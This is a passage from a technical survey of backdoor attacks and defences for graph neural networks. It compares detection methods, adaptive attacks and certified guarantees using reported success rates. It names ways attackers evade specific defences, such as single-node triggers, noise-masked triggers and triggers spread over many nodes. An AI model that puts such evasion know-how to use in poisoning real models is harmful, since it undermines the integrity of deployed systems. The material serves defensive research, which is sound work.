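where $x_i$ contains the real features and $x_i'$ the rebuilt ones. A cosine similarity of 0.5 gives a score of 8, and one of 0.9 gives 1,000. Outlier removal flags nodes that are hard to rebuild, but PRAETORIAN flags those that are too easy. Genuine neighbours vary, whereas trigger nodes come from the same generator and often reveal each other's features.

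The defender computes a node's external-influence score by counterfactual masking, which means hiding the node's features from an ordinary classifier and measuring how much the predictions for its neighbours change on average. A trigger node that determines its victim's label should have a high score.

Yang and colleagues prove that if a backdoor has a high success rate and works by exerting real influence on the victim, it must have non-negligible influence of at least one of these two kinds. This supports the choice of scores but does not guarantee detection, because the scores only approximate the theoretical quantities in the theorem, and "non-negligible" influence could still be too small to distinguish from that of genuine nodes.

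The experiments show why a defender needs both. These are success rates on OGB-arxiv with one score or the other:

| Attack | Internal correlation only | External influence only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subgraph | 0.0% | 48.6% | 0.0% |
| GTA | 96.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UGBA | 0.2% | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| DPGBA | 0.0% | 92.7% | 0.0% |

Which score works also depends on the graph. On Pubmed, the UGBA attack succeeded 54.4% of the time when the defence used internal correlation alone, and 4.1% of the time when it used external influence alone.

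PRAETORIAN combines the scores and passes them along the links, so that a trigger node also raises its victim's score. It then sorts the nodes by score and cuts the list at the largest gap. With scores of 9.1, 8.7, 8.5, 2.0 and 1.9, the cut would come after the third. If the scores do not form two separate groups, it flags nothing, which should protect clean graphs better than deleting a fixed share. It also ignores any label with fewer than five suspicious nodes, so an attacker who needed only four would escape detection.

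The last step removes the flagged victims and trigger nodes from ordinary training and instead trains the model not to give them the target label. Removal alone left an average attack success rate of 66.1%, which agrees with RIGBD's result that deleting poisoned nodes is not enough. The full method reduced the average success rate over four attacks and four datasets from 85.0% to 0.55%. Average clean accuracy was 68.8%, compared with 69.5% for models trained on clean graphs.

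### Features that do not fit the neighbourhood

RIGBD has no trigger edges to cut if the attacker writes the trigger into a node's own features, as SPEAR does. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* reports that SPEAR kept a success rate above 60% against RIGBD on all four datasets. The paper proposes CoGBD (Consistency-guided Graph Backdoor Defense) to handle both kinds of trigger, because adding a strange neighbour or changing the node itself should make the node fit its neighbourhood less well.

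The paper measures this fit as the cosine similarity between a node's features and the combined features of its neighbours. In the SPEAR test on OGB-arxiv, clean nodes averaged 0.81 and poisoned nodes 0.09. But on Flickr the averages were 0.32 and 0.31, so similarity alone could hardly separate the two groups.

According to a theorem in the paper, any effective backdoor makes poisoned nodes fit their neighbours less well, on average, than clean nodes do. This seems too general, because the attack that changes only training labels leaves every feature and link in the training graph unchanged. Its poisoned nodes can therefore still fit their neighbours well.

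CoGBD trains a network to rebuild both a node's features $x$ and the combined features of its neighbours $m$. Writing the rebuilt versions as $\bar x$ and $\bar m$, the node's error is

$$e = \lVert x - \bar x \rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert m - \bar m \rVert^2 + \beta \lVert x - \bar m \rVert^2$$

The last term tests fit most directly. Suppose an attacker adds the rare word to a paper, so that $x = (1, 1)$, while its neighbours combine to $m = (1, 0)$. If the network produces $\bar x = (1, 0.2)$ and $\bar m = (1, 0.1)$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both 1, the error is $0.64 + 0.01 + 0.81 = 1.46$. With the same outputs, an unaltered paper with $x = (1, 0)$ would have an error of 0.06.

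By default, CoGBD flags the 3% of nodes with the largest errors. It cuts the links of flagged nodes without labels, because these may belong to triggers. It trains the final model against the labels of the other flagged nodes. It also weights nodes by their errors to limit the damage from wrong flags.

Flagging 3% of nodes by default must produce many wrong flags in some cases. On OGB-arxiv, 3% is about 4,100 nodes, but SPEAR poisoned only 565. On Cora, 3% is too low for attacks that add nodes. The attacker poisoned 40 papers and attached 120 trigger nodes, but 3% of the training graph is about 69 nodes, so the default would miss more than half of those 160 nodes.

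With CoGBD, all four attacks tested had a success rate of 0% on Cora. Across four datasets, the highest attack success rate was 7.3%, for SPEAR on Pubmed, and clean accuracy stayed close to that of an undefended model. Without the last term of the error, DPGBA's success rate on OGB-arxiv was 79.3%. CoGBD's results also depend on the settings $\alpha$ and $\beta$, and the experiments tried nine values of each. A real defender would find it harder to choose good settings, because they do not have the trigger and cannot measure the success rate.

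CoGBD and PRAETORIAN can both detect DPGBA's triggers, although CoGBD detects triggers because they are hard to rebuild and PRAETORIAN because they are easy to rebuild. This is probably possible because a trigger node can be very different from its neighbours and still differ from them in a predictable way. CoGBD would detect the difference, and PRAETORIAN's autoencoder could learn the pattern.

### Several models instead of one

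Feng, Ma and Dai (2025), in *Backdoor or Manipulation?*, use a mixture of experts, a model with many small GNNs and a router that chooses a few of them for each node. They trained 48 experts on OGB-arxiv and found that UGBA succeeded less than 20% of the time against about a fifth of them. These experts presumably relied on neighbours other than the trigger. However, the ordinary router sent fewer than 20% of the attacked nodes to experts that could resist the attack.

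RGMoE changes how both the experts and the router are trained. An extra training loss penalises experts that rely on the same neighbours, so any one trigger should affect fewer of them. The router learns to treat wide disagreement between the experts' predictions for a node as a warning, and responds by giving less weight to experts that agree with each other and more to those that differ.

Feng and colleagues report that RGMoE resists backdoors, altered links and injected nodes better than the defences they compared it with. The approach depends on most experts being wrong about an attacked node. If a node is clean but difficult, the majority may well be right, and the router would then favour the wrong experts.

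## Do those defences hold up in other groups' tests and against attackers who know them?

Edge pruning, outlier removal and RIGBD each did much worse in a later test by another group than in the paper that introduced it. Attacks against DShield, PRAETORIAN and CoGBD have success rates near zero in tests by the defences' own designers. None of those three papers compares its method with the other two, so they provide no independent check on one another's results.

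### The same attacks in two sets of tests

Yang and colleagues, who designed PRAETORIAN, compared it with four other defences on four attacks and four graphs, or 16 combinations. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, which introduced CoGBD, tested the same four defences on the same graphs with three of those attacks: GTA, UGBA and DPGBA. One of the four defences is GNNGuard, a 2020 method against adversarial examples that gives less weight to neighbours with a low cosine similarity to the node. The table shows average attack success rates:

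| Defence | PRAETORIAN tests, all 16 combinations | PRAETORIAN tests, the 12 shared ones | CoGBD tests, the same 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 95.4% | 98.3% |
| GNNGuard | 35.1% | 39.8% | 47.7% |
| Outlier removal | 53.2% | 56.3% | 42.7% |
| Edge pruning | 62.3% | 73.7% | 48.7% |
| RIGBD | 55.4% | 65.1% | 5.1% |
| The paper's own method | 0.55% | 0.6% | 0.4% |

The two papers' results differ most for RIGBD. Zhang, Lin and colleagues, who designed it, reported success rates of at most 0.34% for these three attacks. The CoGBD tests roughly support that finding, with a highest rate of 13.2%. In the PRAETORIAN tests, RIGBD's results varied widely. It cut UGBA's success rate to zero on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, but left it at 92.5% on Cora and 95.5% on Pubmed. Other results were in between, such as the drop in GTA's success rate on Flickr from 100% to 44.7%. Liu and Li's attack CP-GBA also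 succeeded against RIGBD about 90% of the time.

GNNGuard was the best of the older methods in the PRAETORIAN tests, although it wasn't designed to stop backdoors. Its results also varied widely around the average. On Pubmed, it kept the success rates of all four attacks between 8% and 17%, but UGBA still succeeded 98% of the time on both Flickr and OGB-arxiv.

The CoGBD tests also included SPEAR, which writes its trigger into a node's own features. RIGBD left SPEAR's success rate at 62.3% on Cora, 90.0% on Pubmed, 100.0% on Flickr and 96.6% on OGB-arxiv. Without a defence, it was 92.8% to 100%. RIGBD's failure here is more convincing than its failure on UGBA because SPEAR adds no trigger links for RIGBD to delete. *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense* found that deleting links around SPEAR's poisoned nodes changed predictions no more than deleting links around clean ones. GNNGuard did little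 better than RIGBD, leaving SPEAR's success rates at 44.9% to 97.5%.

### Why the results differ

The strength of the attack is one likely reason the results differ. Yang and colleagues poisoned 10 nodes on Cora and 40 on Pubmed, while the CoGBD tests used 40 and 160. In an extra test, Yang and colleagues found that RIGBD held UGBA's success rate to 0.44% with 40 poisoned nodes and a pruning threshold of 0.5. With 10 poisoned nodes and a threshold of 0.1, the success rate was 92.4%. They changed both settings at once, so we cannot tell which one mattered.

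Their explanation of this result is also confused. They first say RIGBD is effective against large attacks but weak against subtle ones, then explain why it would fail against large ones. They argue that a dense trigger has spare links, so it keeps some of its influence when RIGBD deletes some of them. That could be true of DPGBA on OGB-arxiv, where they found three links between each trigger and its victim, but it cannot explain a failure caused by having fewer poisoned nodes.

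The number of poisoned nodes also cannot explain the differences on Flickr and OGB-arxiv, where both papers used 160 and 565:

| Attack and dataset | Defence | PRAETORIAN tests | CoGBD tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTA, OGB-arxiv | RIGBD | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA, Flickr | RIGBD | 85.7% | 9.8% |
| UGBA, Flickr | GNNGuard | 97.8% | 0.0% |
| DPGBA, OGB-arxiv | Edge pruning | 90.9% | 0.2% |

Part of the gap for edge pruning and outlier removal may come from when the defender applies them. Both can also clean the test graph, which disconnects the trigger before it can activate a backdoor in the model. Yang and colleagues used them only during training, so every trigger reached the model intact at test time. This treats all the methods alike but understates how much the two older ones could protect a user. Zhang and Dai's outlier removal stopped GTA completely in their own tests. When it was used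 only in training, GTA's success rate on Cora was 98.5%, slightly above the 97.9% without any defence.

Tuning may matter just as much, because a defence's designers usually know which settings make it work, while another group has to find them. Yang and colleagues chose each defence's settings on validation data and describe this as favourable to the older methods. They used no information about test-time triggers, which is realistic. But validation data without triggers mainly measures accuracy on clean nodes, and the most accurate settings may be those that interfere least with the attack.

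### When a defence helps the attacker

In the DShield tests by Yu and colleagues, edge pruning raised the success rates of two attacks that changed features. EBA rose from 71.8% to 100% on Cora and from 56.9% to 100% on Flickr, and GCBA rose from 81.7% to 99.7% on Cora.

Yu and colleagues explain that a defence can remove normal nodes or edges and so increase the influence of the poisoned ones. Pruning is likely to do this when the trigger is in a node's features, because changing those features makes the node less similar to its genuine neighbours, and pruning cuts links between dissimilar nodes. If a node loses three of its four links, its own features go from a fifth to a half of the average taken over it and its neighbours, which strengthens the trigger.

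In the CoGBD tests, pruning also raised SPEAR's success rate on Cora, Pubmed and OGB-arxiv, but only by two to three percentage points, as the rate had less room to rise. On Flickr, pruning lowered it by four points. A user who knows only that pruning stops GTA could therefore prune and make a different attack more successful.

### What the rate would be without a backdoor

Yu and colleagues ran five of their attacks with a useful control, which they call "no-poison". They trained a model on a graph without triggers and then measured the attack success rate as usual. Three of the five attacks combine two earlier ones, each with its own target label. AdaDA and AdaCA are versions of UGBA and GCBA designed to evade DShield. These are the results on Pubmed:

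| Attack | Clean training graph | Poisoned, no defence | Poisoned, with DShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| UGBA and LGCB | 37.9% | 88.7% | 0.2% |
| UGBA and GCBA | 39.6% | 91.9% | 2.9% |
| GCBA and PerCBA | 39.5% | 89.0% | 13.4% |
| AdaDA | 40.2% | 88.7% | 32.6% |
| AdaCA | 3.8% | 87.9% | 5.7% |

In the first row, poisoning the training graph accounts for 51 percentage points of the 89% attack success rate, so that rate alone overstates the backdoor's effect by 38 points.

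The obvious explanation is that the triggers push many papers towards the target class even in a clean model. The tests may also have counted papers that already belonged to that class, although Yu and colleagues define the rate to exclude them. Their usual target was the second class, which in the standard datasets contains about 39% of the papers in Pubmed and 8% of those in Cora. The control rates on Cora were between 8% and 9%. AdaCA's 3.8% on Pubmed does not fit the second explanation well. Under either explanation, a rate of about 40% on Pubmed is weak evidence of a backdoor.

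DShield may therefore not have really failed against TRAP on Pubmed, although it only reduced the attack success rate from 48.3% to 45.8%. Yu and colleagues did not run the control for TRAP, but if its baseline was also about 40%, the backdoor added only about eight points even without a defence. AdaDA's 32.6% is lower than the rate on the clean graph, although it looks like a partial success for the attacker.

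DShield's weak results on OGB-arxiv are harder to explain away, because the control rates there were below 5%. GB-FGSM, a single-node attack, still succeeded 35.7% of the time with a GCN. With a GAT, GB-FGSM succeeded 32.0% of the time and GTA 31.9%.

An attack success rate of zero can also be misleading. Yu and colleagues tested random smoothing, which trains on randomly thinned graphs, with a GAT on Flickr. The success rates of all seven dirty-label attacks fell to 0.00%, but clean accuracy was 40.35% in every test, compared with about 49% without a defence. The identical accuracies suggest that the model put almost every image in the same class, which stops any attack that targets a different class.

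Something similar may have happened in the PRAETORIAN tests. On Flickr, outlier removal and edge pruning cut GTA's success rate to zero and left clean accuracy at 40.8% and 40.0%. The problem is hard to see from clean accuracy there because the undefended model had only 42.6%. The damage was obvious on OGB-arxiv, where both methods also stopped GTA but clean accuracy fell from 62.7% to about 39%.

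### Why removing the poisoned nodes is not enough

PRAETORIAN found 94.6% of the poisoned nodes and 91.2% of the trigger nodes on average, and more than 98% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned. But when Yang and colleagues only removed those nodes and retrained the model normally, the average attack success rate was still 66.1%.

Part of the reason is that the defence misses some poisoned nodes. On OGB-arxiv, PRAETORIAN found 86.6% of DPGBA's 565 poisoned nodes, which leaves about 76. In tests by Dai and colleagues, GTA, a different attack, had a 37% success rate on this graph with only 80 poisoned nodes.

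But missed nodes cannot fully explain the 66.1% average attack success rate that remained after PRAETORIAN's removals. In six of the 16 combinations, it found every poisoned node and every trigger node. Even if removal had no effect in the other ten, where the undefended success rate averaged 79.5%, those six would have to average about 44% to produce the overall figure. Unless removal made some of the other attacks stronger, the triggers must often have fooled models trained without any poisoned nodes.

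This agrees with the test by Zhang, Lin and colleagues, in which DPGBA's triggers fooled a clean Cora model 34.7% of the time. Yu and colleagues found much lower rates in their controls on Cora and Flickr, so the effect probably depends on how the attacker makes the triggers. Cleaning the training data cannot stop triggers that fool a clean model, which is why PRAETORIAN, RIGBD, DShield and CoGBD all train the final model against the nodes they flag.

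This works only if most of the flagged nodes are poisoned. Yang and colleagues tried a version of PRAETORIAN on Pubmed that flags a fixed 1% of nodes as possible triggers and treats the nodes linked to them as victims. It found 97% of the poisoned nodes, but only 19% of the suspected victims were poisoned, and the attacks still succeeded 65.8% of the time. The normal version found 92% of the poisoned nodes, but 95% of the nodes it flagged were poisoned, and the attacks succeeded only 1.0% of the time. CoGBD also flags a fixed share of nodes, 3% by default, and does well on Pubmed in its own tests. The two results do not contradict each other, because CoGBD uses different scores and weights each node by how suspicious it looks, but they make an independent test of CoGBD more desirable.

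### Attackers who know the defence

Research on adversarial examples gives a reason to distrust tests that use only existing attacks. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues, 2022) tested seven popular defences, including GNNGuard, with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of the defences were no better than an undefended model, or only slightly better. Their good reputation had come from tests with attacks that were not adapted to them.

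The precedent does not fully apply, because a backdoor attacker has to fix the training triggers before the defender trains anything, whereas an attacker with full knowledge of a finished model can calculate changes against that exact model. Yu and colleagues use this difference to explain why AdaDA and AdaCA failed.

For AdaDA, the attacker trains their own copy of DShield's label-free model and adds a loss that moves the poisoned nodes close to genuine nodes of the target class. For AdaCA, the attacker does the same with the UMAP distances DShield uses to compare important features. The defender then trains a new label-free model and reruns UMAP on the finished graph, so the distances differ from those the attacker prepared for. Against DShield on Cora, AdaDA had a success rate of 4.4% and AdaCA had 0.7%.

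These two attacks are fairly mild tests, since each targets only one of DShield's two signs. An attacker could prepare triggers against many differently trained copies of the model, so that the triggers depend less on any one copy's weights. The attacks also don't exploit DShield's simplest limits, such as its assumption that the attacker poisons less than half of a class, or its inability to pick out the target label when there are only two classes.

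Yang and colleagues tried a wider range of adaptive attacks on PRAETORIAN. In the most successful small one, the attacker uses a single trigger node, which leaves no pattern among several trigger nodes to detect. They attach it only to nodes that already belong to the target class, so that hiding the trigger changes the predictions less. These are the success rates on Cora before and after PRAETORIAN:

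| Poisoned nodes | Based on DPGBA | Based on UGBA |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 53.7% → 18.1% | 92.2% → 6.8% |
| 20 | 70.9% → 15.8% | 90.3% → 4.2% |
| 40 | 67.0% → 0.4% | 93.7% → 0.4% |
| 160 | 81.2% → 0.0% | 93.1% → 0.3% |

When the DPGBA version of the attack used ten poisoned nodes, PRAETORIAN found only 28% of them. Using more poisoned nodes or larger triggers gave it more evidence and made the attack easier to stop. Yang and colleagues conclude that an attacker who wants to keep clean accuracy intact can achieve an attack success rate of at most 18.1%.

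The 18.1% figure is the highest rate they measured, not a proven limit. It also comes from the smallest number of poisoned nodes tested. PRAETORIAN ignores any label with fewer than five suspicious nodes, so attacks with fewer than ten poisoned nodes are worth testing separately. Still, 18.1% may not be much of a success for the attacker, since DPGBA's three-node triggers achieved 34.7% on a clean Cora model.

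Yang and colleagues knew of no public code for two recent clean-label attacks, so they built their own by adapting earlier attacks. These adapted versions may be weaker than attacks designed from the start to work with correct labels.

Three other adaptive attacks failed more clearly:

- The attacker weakens the training triggers by dropping some of their nodes and shrinking their features, then uses full-strength triggers at test time. The average success rate fell from 85.3% to 0%.
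- The attacker plants triggers for several target labels. DPGBA fell from 90.4% to 0.0%, and UGBA from 96.0% to 2.2%.
- The attacker copies PRAETORIAN and trains DPGBA's trigger generator against the copy. The success rate fell from 98.1% to 0.0%.

The last attack came closer to evading PRAETORIAN than its final success rate suggests. Two of the three nodes in each trigger escaped the initial detection, and PRAETORIAN caught the trigger through the third. Under this attack, clean accuracy was also lower with the defence (68.1%) than without it (71.6%), which might satisfy an attacker who only wants to make the model unreliable.

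An attack with random noise got past PRAETORIAN. The attacker adds noise to every trigger node, 30 times as large as the normal variation in the features, to hide the pattern the nodes would otherwise share. To keep a success rate of 80% on Cora, the attacker needed at least 80 poisoned nodes or very large triggers, and clean accuracy fell by at least ten percentage points. Yang and colleagues present this as a dilemma that any attacker would face, but their results on Pubmed weaken the claim, because an attacker with about 640 poisoned nodes or 50-node triggers could reach 80% there while clean accuracy fell by as little as two points.

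They reply that counting each node's links would easily detect so many changes, but they report no test of this check. It would probably catch a node with 50 new neighbours, but it might well miss an attacker who spreads small triggers over 640 nodes, because each node would gain only a few links.

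## Can resistance to a graph backdoor be proved?

Testing a defence with adaptive attacks can show that it fails, but cannot rule out a better attack. A certified defence comes with a proof, called a certificate, that no trigger within a stated limit can change a given prediction. The limit might be on the number of changed links or on how much each feature can change. Researchers have proved such guarantees for GNNs, but most cover either very small triggers or only some of the changes an attacker can make.

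A certificate may cover the attacker's changes to the training data, to the test input, or to both. A certificate for the test input proves that a small trigger cannot change the label the trained model gives a particular graph, even if poisoned training data gave the model a backdoor. It does not prove that the label is correct. A certificate for the training data proves that the model would have made the same prediction if an attacker had altered some of the training examples.

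Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test examples that a model classifies correctly and would provably still classify correctly after any change within the limit. If a model gives every example the same label, no trigger can change its output. With two equally large classes, its certified accuracy is 50% against triggers of any size, so results near 50% on such a task mean little.

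### Voting on random samples

Zhang and colleagues also adapted a certified defence, randomised subsampling, to their random-subgraph attack. The defence treats a graph with $n$ nodes as a list of $s = n(n-1)/2$ node pairs, each either linked or not. To classify the graph, the defender picks $z$ pairs at random, keeps any links within those pairs, and deletes all other links. The model then labels this thinned graph. The defender repeats the process many times and uses the most common label.

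A small trigger changes few pairs, so most samples miss it. If the trigger changes $R$ pairs, the probability that a sample contains none of them is

$$q = \binom{s-R}{z} \Big/ \binom{s}{z}$$

Samples that miss the trigger are the same as samples of the clean graph, so their votes stay the same. In the worst case, every other sample turns against the original label. If that label had a share $p$ of the votes, it keeps at least $p - (1-q)$, which is still a majority if

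$$q > 1.5 - p$$

For example, a graph of 12 nodes has 66 pairs, and the defender samples 7 of them. A trigger of three nodes changes at most 3 pairs, so a sample misses it with probability

$$\frac{59 \times 58 \times 57}{66 \times 65 \times 64} \approx 0.71$$

The label is then safe if it had more than 79% of the votes. A trigger of six nodes can change 15 pairs, and a sample misses all of them only 15% of the time, so even a unanimous vote gives no guarantee. Even four nodes are too many, because they have six pairs and the probability of missing all six is 0.496, just under the half needed for a guarantee when the vote is unanimous.

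The defender can only estimate $p$ from samples. Zhang and colleagues use 100 samples and a lower bound on $p$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. If all 100 samples agree, this bound is 0.933, so $q$ has to exceed 0.567.

### Certified and observed protection on Twitter

By default, the defence samples 10% of the pairs, which makes $q$ roughly $0.9^R$, or 0.59 for five changed pairs and 0.53 for six. The certificate can therefore cover at most five changed links, however large the graph is. A trigger of four nodes can change six links, so the certificate can only cover triggers of up to three nodes. This agrees with the experiments on Twitter, where Zhang and colleagues found that every certified trigger size was below 10% of the average graph's 63 nodes.

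Their default 13-node trigger changes about 38 links. The defence still lowered this trigger's success rate by 39 percentage points, while accuracy on clean graphs fell by only two points. With a 19-node trigger, which is 30% of the average graph's size, the success rate fell by less than one point. The improvement against the smaller trigger is an experimental result without a proof, so a better attack might undo it. The paper also reports the size of this improvement inconsistently. Another table gives a success rate of 35% with the defence, which would be a drop of 47 points from 82%.

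On average, a sample contains 8 of the 78 node pairs in the 13-node trigger and 17 of the 171 in the 19-node trigger. If the model has learnt to react to unusually dense patches, it may recognise one from 17 pairs.

The defender also has to train the model on thinned graphs, presumably because a model trained on complete graphs has never seen one with nine tenths of its links missing. With ordinary training, the defended model classified only 48% of the Twitter graphs correctly without an attack, and the attack succeeded 97% of the time when the training data was poisoned. Training on thinned graphs raised clean accuracy to 71% and lowered the attack's success rate to 35%.

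Sampling fewer pairs would extend the guarantee to larger triggers but leave the model less information. If 1% of pairs were sampled, a unanimous vote could certify triggers of up to ten nodes on an average Twitter graph. Each sample would then have only about ten links among 63 nodes, which is probably too few for a model to tell a fake user from a genuine one.

The certificate covers only changes to links, not to node features. This may help explain why the feature attack by Dong and colleagues did so well against randomised smoothing, the family of methods that includes subsampling.

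### Smoothing for single nodes

Yu and colleagues tested random smoothing in node classification, where it removes some nodes at random and masks features of the others. They report no certificates, so their results show only how well the method works in practice. These are success rates with a GCN, before and after smoothing:

| Attack | Cora | Pubmed | Flickr | OGB-arxiv |
|---|---|---|---|---|
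| Random subgraph | 53.1% → 8.1% | 62.8% → 51.1% | 98.9% → 0.0% | 84.8% → 5.7% |
| GTA | 96.2% → 94.8% | 96.5% → 97.5% | 95.2% → 0.2% | 52.1% → 22.1% |
| UGBA | 97.5% → 90.4% | 93.3% → 59.7% | 94.8% → 0.0% | 99.4% → 99.0% |
| GB-FGSM (one trigger node) | 97.3% → 97.3% | 99.7% → 100.0% | 100.0% → 98.8% | 82.9% → 80.6% |
| PerCBA | 84.9% → 85.2% | 100.0% → 88.5% | 7.1% → 23.7% | 18.1% → 43.5% |

Smoothing worked best against the random subgraph attack, which uses unoptimised triggers. On Flickr, it cut the success rates of five of the seven dirty-label attacks to almost zero, but clean accuracy fell from about 51% to 41%. This accuracy was almost identical after every attack, so the GCN, like the GAT in the same study, probably gave most clean images the same label.

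GB-FGSM and LGCB, which both use a single trigger node, still succeeded against the Flickr model about 98% of the time. A defender who tested only the other five attacks might have accepted the ten-point loss in accuracy without knowing that a one-node trigger could defeat the defence. On the other three graphs, accuracy fell by only two to six points, but most attacks remained effective.

### Dividing the graph instead of sampling it

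*Distributed Backdoor Attacks on Federated Graph Learning and Certified Defenses* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that the subsampling certificate covers only links and has a small chance of being wrong. The paper's new certificate also covers features and is deterministic. Although developed for federated learning, it works with any model that labels whole graphs.

The defender divides the test graph into $T$ fragments:

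1. A hash function, which turns any text into a number that looks random but is always the same for the same text, assigns each node to one of $T$ groups.
2. The same function assigns each link to a group, based on the names of the two nodes it joins.
3. Fragment $t$ contains all the nodes, but only the links in group $t$ and the features of the nodes in group $t$. All other features become zero.
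4. The model labels each fragment, and the most common label wins.

Each link, and each node's features, appear in only one fragment, so changing one of them can alter only one vote. One altered vote can reduce the winner's lead by two. If the winning label $y$ has $T_y$ votes and the runner-up $z$ has $T_z$, the prediction is safe against any

$$m \le \left\lfloor \frac{T_y - T_z + \mathbb{1}(y < z) - 1}{2} \right\rfloor$$

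changes, where $\mathbb{1}(y<z)$ is 1 if the winner has the lower class number, because ties go to that class. For example, if the lower-numbered class leads by 24 votes to 6, nine changes could at worst produce a 15–15 tie, which it would still win. Yang and colleagues prove that no larger limit is possible without more knowledge of the model.

On Bitcoin, the largest certified size was 13 changes with 30 fragments and 23 with 50. A fully linked trigger of four nodes, the default size in the paper's attack tests, can change four sets of features and six links, which makes ten changes in all. A limit of 13 covers this trigger but not one of five nodes, which can make 15 changes. A limit of 23 covers triggers of up to six nodes.

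Certified accuracy against 13 changes was 44% with 30 fragments and 58% with 50, compared with an ordinary accuracy of about 73%. These figures should be read with caution. In the Bitcoin dataset that Zhang and colleagues used, the two classes were equally large, so a model that always gave the same label would score 50%. The graphs in that dataset average fewer than 12 nodes and roughly 20 links. If Yang and colleagues used the same graphs, an average fragment in the 30-part division had less than one link and the features of less than half a node. Many fragments would then have been almost empty, and the model may have given them all the same label.

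Fine-tuning the model on fragments of the honest participants' graphs raised certified accuracy on Bitcoin and two sets of molecules and proteins, but lowered it on three datasets with larger or denser graphs. Yang and colleagues suggest that the model could not learn to give a large, dense graph and its much sparser fragments the same label.

They also report that none of their own triggers produced the target label after the vote, on any of six datasets, and call this a certified backdoor accuracy of zero. But they tested only particular triggers, so the result does not guarantee that other triggers would fail. The vote gave the correct label to 100% of the triggered graphs in four datasets, but those datasets have only two classes, so a graph that avoids the target label must get the other one. The 96% on COLLAB, which has three classes, and the 92% on a Reddit dataset with five are better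 evidence that the fragments keep useful information.

The guarantee also does not cover attacks that add nodes, such as BadImplant. Every fragment contains all the nodes, even when it lacks their features, so an added node would appear in every fragment and could affect every vote.

GraphProt, a certified defence from 2025, also labels whole graphs by a vote over subgraphs, after filtering out unusual links and features. It needs no access to the model's weights, so it suits a user who can only query someone else's model. But such a user cannot retrain the model on subgraphs, and that retraining made a large difference to subsampling on Twitter.

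### Guarantees about poisoned training data

Proving resistance to tampered training data is harder, because every possible change to the data could produce a different model. Gosch and colleagues list 15 earlier certificates against backdoors or tampering with training data. Three of these cover backdoors and one works for node classification, but none does both. Their method, QPCert, covers altered features in the training graph and in the test node at the same time.

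QPCert avoids retraining by using a known result about very wide neural networks. With a suitable training loss, such a network makes the same predictions as a support vector machine, a simpler classifier that compares each new example with the labelled ones. For two classes, the score of test node $t$ is

$$\sum_{i} y_i\, \alpha_i\, Q_{ti}$$

where the sum runs over the labelled nodes. $y_i$ is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on the class, $\alpha_i$ is a weight found in training, and $Q_{ti}$ measures how strongly training on node $i$ affects the prediction for $t$. The sign of the score gives the predicted class.

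If the attacker can change features by at most $\delta$, the defender can calculate a range that each $Q_{ti}$ must stay within. Suppose two labelled nodes, one in each class, both have a weight of 1. If their values of $Q$ are 0.8 and 0.3, the score is $0.8 - 0.3 = 0.5$. If the attacker can shift each value by up to 0.2, the worst score is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. The score stays positive, so the prediction is certified. With shifts of up to 0.3, the worst score is $0.5 - 0.6 = -0.1$, so the prediction is not certified.

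In reality, the weights $\alpha_i$ also change when the model trains on altered data. QPCert therefore writes the conditions for a fully trained model as linear constraints, some with yes-or-no variables, and uses a standard solver to find the worst score that satisfies them. The search allows some combinations of values that no real attacker could produce, so a prediction without a certificate may still be safe. Gosch and colleagues compared the certificates with attacks and found little gap between them for small changes to the data, though the gap grew as the changes got bigger.

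The method needs much more computation as the number of labelled nodes $m$ grows, because each test node requires solving a problem with $(m+1)^2 + 5m$ variables. That is 541 variables with 20 labelled nodes, as in their tests with two classes, and would be more than 180 million with the roughly 13,500 labelled nodes that Dai and colleagues used on OGB-arxiv.

The guarantee is exact only for infinitely wide networks. With $h$ units in a layer, the network's output differs from that of the infinitely wide network by at most a constant times $\ln h / \sqrt{h}$, with high probability. Without the constant, the bound is 0.09 for 10,000 units but 0.69 for 16, the width of Kipf and Welling's GCN for Cora. A certificate for the infinitely wide version of such a narrow model therefore proves little about the model itself.

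QPCert also assumes that labels and links stay the same and that feature changes are small. On a two-class version of Cora with continuous features, Gosch and colleagues describe a limit $\delta$ of up to 0.1 as small to intermediate. In the original Cora, where features are 0 or 1, adding a word changes a feature by 1, so a limit of 0.1 would allow no change. The guarantee suits data such as sensor readings better than data where the attacker adds or removes whole words.

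*Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* (2024) presents a related certificate, which uses the same theory of wide networks to check whether flipped training labels could change a prediction. It mentions an earlier attack in which one flipped label lowered a GCN's accuracy by more than 17% on a small citation graph. A dirty-label backdoor changes labels as well as features or links, and separate guarantees against each kind of change do not guarantee resistance to both together.

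Another approach divides the training data into parts, trains a separate model on each, and lets the models vote. A poisoned example can affect only one model, so ten poisoned examples can change at most ten votes, which cannot overturn a lead of more than 20. Gosch and colleagues list four certificates based on voting among models, but classify none as covering backdoors or node classification.

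This is difficult on graphs. Cora has about 217 labelled papers, so each of 50 models would have only about four from which to learn seven classes. The links between the parts would also have to be cut, or message passing could carry a trigger from one part to another. Datasets of whole graphs avoid this second problem, but attackers often poison more examples in them. The default attack on COLLAB poisons 166 of the 3,321 training graphs, enough to reach all 50 models.

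Dividing the training data also does not stop triggers that fool a clean model, as DPGBA's sometimes do, because the models trained on the separate parts could all make the same mistake.

### Certified limits and the triggers attackers use

The certificates measure size in different ways, so the fairest comparison is with the changes that actual attacks make:

| Certificate | What the attacker may change | Certified limit | Example of an attack |
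|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised subsampling, Twitter | Links in the test graph | At most 5 links, or a 3-node trigger | Random subgraph: 13 nodes, about 38 changed links |
| Division into fragments, Bitcoin | Links and existing nodes' features in the test graph | 13 changes with 30 fragments, 23 with 50 | Fully linked 4-node trigger: up to 10 changes |
| QPCert | Features of training nodes and the test node | Small changes of up to $\delta$ | UGBA and DPGBA: three new nodes, which it does not cover |

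Subsampling is weakest against the attack it was designed to stop. Its guarantee might cover TRAP, which changes five links in each graph by default, but only if the vote is nearly unanimous. Dividing graphs into fragments could give a guarantee against GTA's three-node triggers, which change at most three links and the features of three nodes. The winning class would need to lead by 12 or 13 votes, and the model would have to stay accurate on the fragmented graphs.

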